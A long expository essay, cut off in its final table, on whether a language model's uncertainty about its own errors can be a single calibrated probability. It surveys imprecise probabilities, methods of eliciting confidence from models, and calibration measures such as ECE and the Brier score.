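# Whether an AI system's uncertainty about its own errors can be a single calibrated probability

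## What an AI system estimates when it estimates its own errors

Many AI systems can produce a self-estimate, which is an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong about one answer or a class of answers. A language model, for example, will attach a percentage to an answer if a user asks. Engineers use self-estimates to decide when a system should look something up, pass a question on or decline to answer. Most self-estimates are a single number. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether one number is enough to describe an uncertain judgement, and the same disagreement now extends to AI systems.

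Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question, and each gives a 50% probability that its answer is right. A user asks one whether the next toss of a fair coin will land heads. The user asks the other whether a minor Victorian engineer was born before 1850, and nothing in that model's training text bears on the matter. Both probabilities seem reasonable, but a reference book would resolve only the uncertainty about the engineer.

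In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a large language model (LLM) might give two answers equal probability. Their example is a quiz question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, which England and Wales hosted jointly. A model might have grounds for finding the two countries equally plausible, which they call indifference, or it might lack the information to prefer either, which they call ignorance. The equal probabilities do not show which reason applies. They therefore propose asking the model for a lowest and a highest probability for each answer, a simple relative of the sets of probabilities that some philosophers use in place of a single one.

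The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an older version with two coins. Someone who has watched a hundred tosses of a fair coin, about half of them heads, should be about 50% confident of heads on the next toss. Someone who holds a coin of unknown bias and has seen no tosses should perhaps be equally confident, by symmetry. The philosopher James Joyce separates the balance of evidence (which way it leans) from its weight (how much of it there is). The balance is the same for both coins, but the weight is much greater for the first.

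Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference appears in how each person would respond to new evidence. If someone starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves their probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.505. If they have seen no tosses, one head moves it from 0.5 to about 0.67. Philosophers call this resistance to change resilience, and a single probability function already contains it. The encyclopedia entry accepts the point but objects that resilience cannot justify the common preference for betting on the fair coin, since the expected winnings are equal. Whether that preference deserves a justification is in dispute.

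Something like resilience exists in language models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' internal representations to estimate how strongly the models support various propositions. Propositions with similar support differed systematically in stability, and these differences were associated with how resilient the models' later behaviour was. So two answers at 50% can differ in stability inside a model, though this doesn't settle how to report the difference.

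### This answer, a class of answers, and the confidence itself

The most familiar self-estimate concerns a single answer. Even this estimate depends on when it is made, because before working on a question a system can only estimate whether it will succeed. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared two frontier models' confidence before and after they worked on a question. The earlier estimates matched actual success only weakly. The later ones generally did better, although confidence stayed high after the models had made up an answer.

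A self-estimate can also concern an error rate, such as how often the system gets chemistry questions wrong. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) measures both kinds of estimate across seven multiple-choice capabilities. It compares a model's average confidence on a task with its measured accuracy there, and separately examines its confidence on each item. A model that gets 70% of chemistry questions right and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has estimated its accuracy on the class perfectly, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. An outsider can also estimate the class rate by marking a sample of the model's answers. In the same study, the error of such estimates fell for every model tested as the number of marked answers grew. This method doesn't work for a single answer, which is either right or wrong and has no rate to sample.

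A system can also estimate how reliable its confidence is, for example how far to trust the 90% it attaches to an answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) used questions with four options, only one of which could be correct, so the confidences in the four should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to between roughly 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answer, and between roughly 198% and 315% when the model did. A system that had this information about itself would have a reason to revise its 90%. Much of the argument over single numbers is about whether the revision should be a different number or a range.

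### Credence, frequency and chance

In the question "How likely is this answer to be wrong?", "likely" can refer to a credence, a relative frequency or an objective chance. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. A relative frequency is a proportion, such as 0.15 when 30 of 200 answers are wrong. An objective chance is a feature of the physical world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

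For a self-estimate the differences matter a good deal. The engineer was born before 1850 or he was not. Once the model has answered, the chance that the answer is wrong is, on the usual view, already 0 or 1. The 50% must then be a credence, or else a frequency over some group of similar answers. (Before the model answers there is something closer to a real chance, because a language model normally picks each word by a weighted lottery and can answer the same question differently on another run.)

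A frequency is counted over a group, which philosophers call a reference class, and every case belongs to many such groups. In the encyclopedia, Alan Hájek asks how probable it is that he will live to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups. Likewise, a model's answer in Portuguese about a drug dose, with a stated confidence of 90%, can be counted among medical answers, numerical answers, Portuguese answers or answers with that stated confidence, and each group can have its own error rate. The frequentist Richard von Mises concluded that "probability of death" has no meaning at all for a single person. By the same reasoning, the probability that this particular answer is wrong would have no meaning either.

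Most philosophers stop short of that and look for rules that connect the three notions. The best known is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which in simplified form reads

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x.

Given only that the chance of A is x, a rational starting credence in A is x. A parallel rule uses relative frequency instead of chance, and the Reflection Principle uses the reasoner's own later credence. All of these rules require a definite x. A system that has made 40 comparable attempts, or that belongs to three reference classes with different error rates, has no definite x to use, so intervals start to look attractive.

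### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a model gives each of 200 answers a 90% probability of being right, and 170 of them (85%) are right. Perfect calibration would have required 180, so the model was overconfident by five percentage points. Bad luck could explain the gap, but if each answer really had an independent 90% chance of being right, a result this poor would occur in only one or two batches out of a hundred.

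Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general definition for a classifier h that assigns a probability h(x) to a yes-or-no outcome y. It is calibrated if, for every value α from 0 to 1,

P(y = 1 | h(x) = α) = α.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability α, the outcome occurs in a proportion α. Frank Ramsey described a similar idea in 1926, using the example of a person who infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome. He held that the person's confidence should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

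Calibration is therefore a property of many answers. One wrong answer at 90% does not show that the 90% was a mistake, since one in ten answers given at 90% should be wrong. Calibration also cannot distinguish a model that gives 50% when predicting a coin toss from one that gives 50% when guessing blindly between yes and no. Over a long run, each is right half the time, so both can be perfectly calibrated.

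### Uncertainty in the world and lack of knowledge

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness in whatever produces the outcome, so that no further information can remove it. They call it epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, so that further information can in principle reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no additional context or training data would let a language model improve on 50%. The uncertainty about the engineer's date of birth seems clearly epistemic.

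The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect definitions from the research literature and show that they conflict even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two hypotheses: the event is certain to happen, or it is certain not to. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, which makes it as large as possible here. Others measure it by how many hypotheses remain, which makes it close to zero. The model faced with the question about the engineer is in much the same position as this learner, so even that plain case gets opposite scores from the two measures.

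Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, because whether an error counts as irreducible depends on which models are allowed. When a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data is collected. That error is irreducible only if the model must be a straight line. A chatbot complicates things further because it can ask questions. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. More knowledge about films can't settle which date the user wants, but a follow-up question can. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing.

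Other researchers who study language models are also dissatisfied with the division. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it "too crude", and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the two categories insufficient and adds a classification along four dimensions. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves would keep the terms as a rough way of stating an intention, provided that researchers define them each time. The disagreement is mostly about where to draw the boundary between the categories and how to measure each one. However that is settled, looking something up would help only one of the two models.

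### Belief, report and rational requirement

Whether an AI system's estimate of its own errors can be a single calibrated probability is three questions. The first is whether the system's state of belief contains a number, or something that behaves like one. The second is whether reporting one number gives the recipient the information they need. The third is what a reasoner with a given body of evidence must do to be rational.

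Language models may not have credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to these models mean it literally, and that the models plausibly have them, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that current techniques might fail to track a model's credences even if it has them.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about the same case, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred one hidden number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number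 did not detectably improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that one number describes much of what capable models do, but the cases concerned patients, games and social science experiments, not the models' own errors. The models were also offered only bets that the event would happen. A reasoner whose credence is an interval might refuse both sides of a bet, and an experiment that offers only one side cannot detect that.

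Keeling and Street point out that getting a calibrated number out of a model is different from measuring its credence, because a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between the two on medical diagnosis, asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If the stated probability contained all the relevant information the model had, adding the decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, though only slightly for the strongest models. Consistent with this, Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses.

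*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that, across 12 models and 38 tasks, self-ratings of effort and ability predicted failure at least as well as stated confidence in most settings. This is evidence against "how confident are you?" being the best question to ask. The recipient might still need only one number, since someone could combine the ratings into a single good probability.

Philosophers who defend precise credences hold that real thinkers lack them only because of limits on computation and introspection. Their opponents hold that even an ideally rational thinker may lack a precise credence when the evidence is poor, and some say that such a thinker ought to lack one. Mark Kaplan objects that a reasoner who forces a definite probability onto every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due".

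The three answers need not agree. A system whose state of belief is a range could report one number with little loss if the recipient is another program that compares it with a threshold. Kirchhof and colleagues also prefer plain numbers in that setting. A system with a precise credence of 0.5 could serve a doctor badly by reporting only "50%", because the doctor would not learn whether another test is worth ordering. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that thinkers with limited computing power need not have one. On that view, an actual machine may reasonably lack a single number where an ideal reasoner would have one.

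## How language models arrive at a confidence in their own answers

Engineers get a confidence score from a language model in four main ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, or ask the question several times and count how often the same answer comes back. They can also ask the model for a number, or train a predictor on a record of its right and wrong answers. Each method yields a number between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the probability that the answer is right, but some of these numbers give the probability of a different event.

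### The probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This method takes the question and the answer the model gave. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

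where x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. A product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so engineers often take the nth root, which gives a typical probability per token.

The probability a model assigns to its answer is the probability that it writes that exact string. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) point out in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that this can be far from the probability that the answer is right. Once a model has written a faulty derivation for a maths problem, the wrong result can follow almost automatically, and its tokens get probabilities near 1. Averaging over the whole derivation gave better calibration than using the final answer alone for every model and problem set they tested, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

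When an answer can be worded in several ways, the probability is split among them, so the figure for any one wording is too low. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem. The engineer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where they also found that large models give well-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions.

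### Agreement among repeated samples

One method is to give the model only the question, many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, took 20 samples, picked the most common answer and used its share as the confidence, so 15 matching answers give 75%. The share estimates how likely the model is to give that answer again. Different wordings of an answer count together if whoever counts them recognises that they mean the same thing.

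The share also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. When the temperature is close to zero, the model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20 for nearly every question. Torrielli and colleagues found that five cases with known answers were enough to tune the temperature.

### Verbalised confidence

An engineer gets a verbalised confidence by giving the model the question, usually with the model's answer, and asking how sure it is. The model generates a number token by token, like any other text. On its face, this number is the probability that the answer is right.

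The wording of the request affects the confidence a model reports. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept 99 trivia questions and their answers fixed and asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence again, either paraphrasing the request or asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Reported confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold solely because the wording changed.

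*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model had already formed something like a confidence in its answer before anyone asked for one. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They examined its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token, at the line break just after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so these activations can't depend on a request that comes later. When the researchers copied them from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. It fell by more than copying between two high-confidence cases could explain. The activations also accounted for differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not.

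### A predictor trained on past answers

In the last method, an engineer trains a predictor on a record of questions, the model's answers and whether each answer was right, then applies it to new answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the predictor. The second model reads a question and an answer and is asked whether the answer is right. The probability it gives to the word "yes" is the confidence.

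This number is the estimated probability that an answer like this one is right. Which answers count as similar depends on the answers in the record and the differences the predictor can detect, so the estimate relies on a reference class that nobody chose.

### One question, four numbers

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) describes an invented clinical case. A model reads a patient's notes and gives probability 0.45 to the reply "urgent review", 0.15 to "immediate escalation" and 0.25 to "routine follow-up", with the rest on other replies. The first two phrases mean the same thing, so the urgent replies add up to 0.60. A correction fitted on other cases might change this to 0.51. If someone asks the model how confident it is, it might print 70%.

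| Method | Number | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.45 | The model writes "urgent review" |
| Agreement, counted by meaning | 0.60 | Another run also recommends urgent action |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.70 | The patient is an urgent case |
| Predictor fitted on past cases | 0.51 | The patient is an urgent case |

The 0.45 is part of the 0.60, so the two don't conflict. In Dixon's example, rewording the prompt splits the same 0.60 into 0.20 and 0.40, which changes the most likely phrase but not the most likely meaning. Only the 0.70 and the 0.51 are about the patient, and no coherent reasoner can hold both as its credence. But a defender of single credences can easily reply that the 0.51 is an outsider's estimate and only the 0.70 comes from the model.

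That reply doesn't work when both numbers come from the model. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash got 90.9% of the questions right. The confidence it wrote along with its answers was off by about 3 points on average. When the researchers showed it the same answers in a second call and asked for the probability that each was true, its estimates averaged 77.6%.

Which method works better also varies between studies. Meyer and colleagues found that verbalised confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement between repeated samples. However, they took only three extra samples per question, and each model made fewer than ten errors. Torrielli and colleagues found the reverse in models that describe another model's activations in words. In one pair of cases, the model stated 100% confidence in both a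 right and a wrong answer, while agreement over 20 samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

### Whether there is one credence behind the numbers

Conflicting confidence reports could still come from one underlying credence, with each report distorting it differently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether they do. The researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded both a token probability, rescaled for calibration, and a verbalised confidence for each answer. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers then repeated the questions with an added option not to answer. Each measure helped predict when a model would choose that option, even after accounting for the other.

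They infer that both numbers are partial readings of a richer internal state. But each number would also improve the prediction if both were noisy readings of a single credence, so this result alone doesn't rule that out.

The same researchers also changed the internal state directly. They averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 high-confidence trials and over 25 low-confidence trials, and took the difference as a direction. They then added a small multiple of this direction to the activations while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined to answer 28.2% of the time with no push, 66.5% with a strong push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with a strong push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2% under the low push to 53.7% under the high one, so the push towards high confidence made the model answer more often without adding to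 its knowledge.

This is good causal evidence that something inside the model controls whether it answers, but weaker evidence that this something is confidence in the answer. The researchers had sorted the trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so their direction partly encodes a tendency not to decline. A later experiment partly addresses this problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) extracted a direction linked to verbalised confidence from Gemma 4, using activations from before the model had seen any mention of declining. Adding this direction also changed how often the model declined.

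The main finding of that paper is that verbalised confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then later chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". When an answer the model stood by was paired with one it withdrew, the first had the higher verbalised confidence more often than a right answer did when paired with a wrong one. The difference averaged 16 percentage points. There was no such gap for token probabilities.

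For the four models that answer without a written chain of reasoning, Kumaran then removed from their verbalised confidence whatever the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still helped predict whether a model would stand by its answer. Given one answer that a model kept and one that it changed, the remainder ranked the two correctly a median of 64% of the time. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, it did so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. This result is harder to reconcile with a single credence, because a second noisy reading of the same number should have helped predict correctness too.

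Kumaran concludes that verbalised confidence is better understood as readiness to commit to an answer than as an estimate of its correctness. The data don't establish this, because a mistaken credence is still a credence. If a model misjudges an answer as probably right, it will state a higher confidence and stand by the answer, but the mistake won't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The remainder behaves much like that. Someone who identifies credences by the choices they guide could count it as part of what the model believes, but would then have to accept that the best predictor of a model's errors may not be the best measure of its beliefs.

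In experiments by Smolin and Wilder, one hidden number per case predicted most of a model's responses, which suggests that a single number could represent a model's uncertainty. But those cases were about patients and games, and a model's confidence in its own answers may well have a more complicated structure.

### Training a model to state one calibrated number

If models don't reliably report a calibrated number, engineers can train them to. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a proper scoring rule, a way of grading forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. The model answers a question and then has to write a confidence from 0 to 100. Before it writes anything, it has a probability qᵢ of writing each number i. The researchers check whether the answer was right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), and adjust the model to reduce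 the loss

q₀(y − 0)² + q₁(y − 0.01)² + … + q₁₀₀(y − 1)².

This is the squared error of each possible report, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the true probability of being right is η. A report of p then costs, on average,

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term is the same for every report, so the report closest to η has the lowest expected loss. With η = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for writing 70, 0.25 for 50 and 0.30 for 100. Li and colleagues prove that the total loss, a weighted average of such expected losses, is lowest when all the weight is on the report closest to η.

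The method therefore aims at a single number. Before the training, a model might be about as likely to write 60 as 90. Ideally, the training removes that spread, along with anything a user could have learned from it.

If a model always gives the same answer to a question, the probability η that it gets the question right is 0 or 1, so a perfectly trained model would state only 0% or 100%. Real models state values in between because they can't fully separate the questions they will get right from those they will get wrong. A stated 67% is then a success rate over questions that the model can't tell apart. The scoring rule rewards reporting that rate accurately, whether or not this group of questions is the one a user cares about.

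The training helps a good deal, but unevenly. Li and colleagues trained three small models on questions that typically require several steps of reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error (roughly, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers) fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on new questions of that type, but only from 0.38 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that commonly mislead people. For Qwen2.5 7B, the error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42 on new multi-step questions and hardly changed on school mathematics.

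### Whether a model has privileged access to its own reliability

Asking a model about its own answers makes the most sense if it has information about them that an outsider lacks. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, a large test of school and professional subjects. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. The researchers attributed this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helped more than any private information Llama had about itself.

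To remove Qwen's advantage, the researchers hid the answers and asked only whether Llama would get each question right. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did so with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "yes" would have done as well. Firmer support comes from the experiment with the option not to answer, in which Kumaran and colleagues found that a simple readout of Gemma's activations ranked right answers above wrong ones only 59% of the time, no better than the token probabilities did.

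A record of past answers helps much more. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on answers from eight different models, each marked right or wrong, to produce what they call a Generalized Correctness Model. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, its calibration error was 0.023, compared with 0.160 for verbalised confidence and 0.219 for P(True). It had never trained on Qwen3 32B's answers, but its confidence in them was better calibrated than Qwen3 32B's own token probabilities. On a new set of questions, it needed a small sample of marked answers to match the calibration of a predictor trained on that set.

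### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at what a model picks up from such a record. They trained ten small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept whole topics out of the training for use as tests. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They also measured its consistency, which is how far it concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

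consistency = 1 − H / log M.

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

Before training, the models' verbalised confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the researchers read the confidence directly from the activations, and its correlation with accuracy on the test topics was 0.73, a success by the usual standards.

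A model's confidence often tracked its consistency more closely than its accuracy. On the medical test topics, the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. On arithmetic the order was reversed, with 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. Averaged over the ten models, confidence on the science questions also correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

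Distance from the training data explains the difference. The arithmetic test topic was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. No training topic was as close to the medical test topics, such as ophthalmology. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence also followed consistency. For individual questions, too, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy.

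Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a readout halfway through the network, consistency tracking remained but most of the accuracy tracking disappeared. The readout was therefore not just picking up the answer probabilities that the network computes at its end.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model reads it off its own state. Accuracy tracking is more like what an observer learns by watching the model's results. If so, a model has some private information about its answers, which makes it odd that other models in the MMLU experiment predicted Llama's results as well as Llama did. Perhaps models trained on similar text are uncertain about the same questions, so that one model's uncertainty could predict another's results, but neither experiment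 tested this. The ten models were also small and answered without written reasoning, and larger models that reason first may behave differently.

### Why consistent errors stay hidden

Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if its preferred option is right and 1% if another is. Its consistency is about 0.88 either way, so a confidence that follows consistency is the same in both cases. On the medical test topics, Qwen3.5 9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy was far lower on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

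Drawing more samples doesn't expose an error that the model repeats in every sample. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight.

Yax and colleagues attribute the problem to the training text, which contains false statements that a model can learn as firmly as true ones. More generally, to predict an accuracy of 1% on a question with four options, a model would need evidence that its answer is wrong, and with that evidence it would presumably have chosen another. People may have the same limitation. In a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, which Yax and colleagues cite, people's confidence in what they had seen followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

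A model can learn where it tends to go wrong from graded answers to similar questions. Models trained on their graded arithmetic answers learned where they made mistakes in arithmetic, including consistent ones, but this didn't carry over to medicine.

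## How calibration is measured, and why it allows several numbers for one answer

Researchers can use graded answers to check the confidence a model states. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence in 100 of its answers, of which 80 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 100, of which 50 are right. The calibration curve plots the share of right answers at each stated confidence, so its two points here are 0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.5 at a confidence of 0.6. A perfectly calibrated model's curve is the diagonal line where the share of right answers equals the stated confidence. A curve below the diagonal, as here, means the model is overconfident, and a curve above it means the model is underconfident. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) illustrates both cases.

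Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. Researchers sort the answers into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. They take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and the average confidence in the bin. For the model above,

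ECE = ½ × |0.8 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.1,

so its confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took the measure from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, and it is now the most common one for AI models.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed expected calibration error (ECE) for six language models on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in 68% of its answers and got 79% of those right. That 21-point gap, weighted by the 68% share of answers, accounts for about 0.14 of the model's total ECE of 0.15. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95% confidence, was right 85% of the time when it did, and had an ECE of 0.08.

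### Bins, sample size and rare errors

The choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose 70 of the answers given 60% confidence had been right instead of 50. The model would then be underconfident by ten points at 60% and overconfident by ten points at 90%. With a bin for each level, its ECE would still be 0.1. With a single bin, the ECE would be zero, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%.

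Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few answers and the share that are correct varies by chance. If a bin holds ten answers to which a perfectly calibrated model gave exactly 80% confidence, the gap between 80% and the observed share correct will average nearly ten percentage points. With 1,000 such answers, it will average about one point. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, and the estimate tends to be too high.

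*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), which tests classifiers of medical conditions, describes a trade-off in the number of bins. Few bins can hide miscalibration that affects only part of the range, while many bins add noise, especially for rare conditions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. More data also helps. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 random samples at each of five sizes, from 50 to 500 items, out of the same set of 771, and the ECE varied far more between the small samples than between the large ones.

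Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no estimator of calibration error is right on average, even in the simplest setting. Their own method uses no bins. It fits a correction to the model's confidences on part of the data, then measures how much the correction improves a score on the rest. A fitted correction can't beat the best possible one, so this estimate is too low on average, whereas the binned estimate is usually too high.

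Sample size matters most when errors are rare. A model with a true error rate of 1% would answer 300 independent test questions without an error about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on such a test excludes only error rates above about 1%. It takes about 3,000 questions without an error to lower that bound to 0.1%. A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore compatible with a confidence of either 99.5% or 99.99%. Over a million uses, those error rates would produce about 5,000 and 100 errors, respectively.

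### The Brier score

ECE also has a weakness that more data can't fix. It is zero for a model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer, like the one with the chemistry questions. In the example, where 130 of 200 answers were right, the model would state 65% every time. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, made the same point about a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that is usually right can get a deceptively low ECE by expressing high confidence in every answer.

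The Brier score, which dates from 1950, also takes into account how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence f and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, and the 100 answers at that level average 0.17. A right answer at 60% scores 0.16 and a wrong one scores 0.36, and the answers at that level average 0.26. The model's Brier score is therefore 0.215.

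Statisticians have known since the 1960s and 1970s that this score is the sum of two parts, B = K + R. If p_c is the share of right answers among the n_c answers given confidence c, then

K = Σ (n_c / N)(p_c − c)² and R = Σ (n_c / N) p_c(1 − p_c).

K measures calibration and is zero if every stated confidence matches the share of correct answers in its group. R measures refinement and is low if the confidence levels sort the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In the example, K is 0.01 and R is 0.205. For the model that always states 65%, K is zero and R is 0.2275, so it is perfectly calibrated but has a worse Brier score. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the same split works for every proper scoring rule. They also show that R is the best score achievable by relabelling the confidence levels without changing the groups.

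ECE and the Brier score can rank the same results in nearly opposite order. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3's answers in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language tested (0.42) but nearly the best Brier score among the languages other than English (0.20). A model that is almost always wrong at about 40% confidence would produce similar figures. The calibration part of its Brier score would be large, but the refinement part would be close to zero because there would be hardly any right answers to separate from the wrong ones. The paper attributes the anomaly to a collapse of the model's ability in Chinese and advises against interpreting calibration measures where accuracy is no better than chance.

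### Four calibrated numbers for one question

Now suppose a model answers 100 questions, 25 of each of four kinds. The table shows how many it gets right.

| | History | Law | Both subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short questions | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 40 of 50 |
| Long questions | 20 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Both lengths | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |

A user asks a short law question and wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. The model gets 70% of all questions right, 50% of law questions, 80% of short questions and 60% of short law questions. Each figure could come from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. One forecaster states 0.7 for every answer. A second goes by subject and states 0.9 for history and 0.5 for law. A third goes by length and states 0.8 for short questions and 0.6 for long ones. A fourth uses all four combinations of subject and length, and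 states 0.6 for short law questions.

| Forecaster | Number for the short law question | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same number for all | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| By subject | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| By length | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| By subject and length | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |

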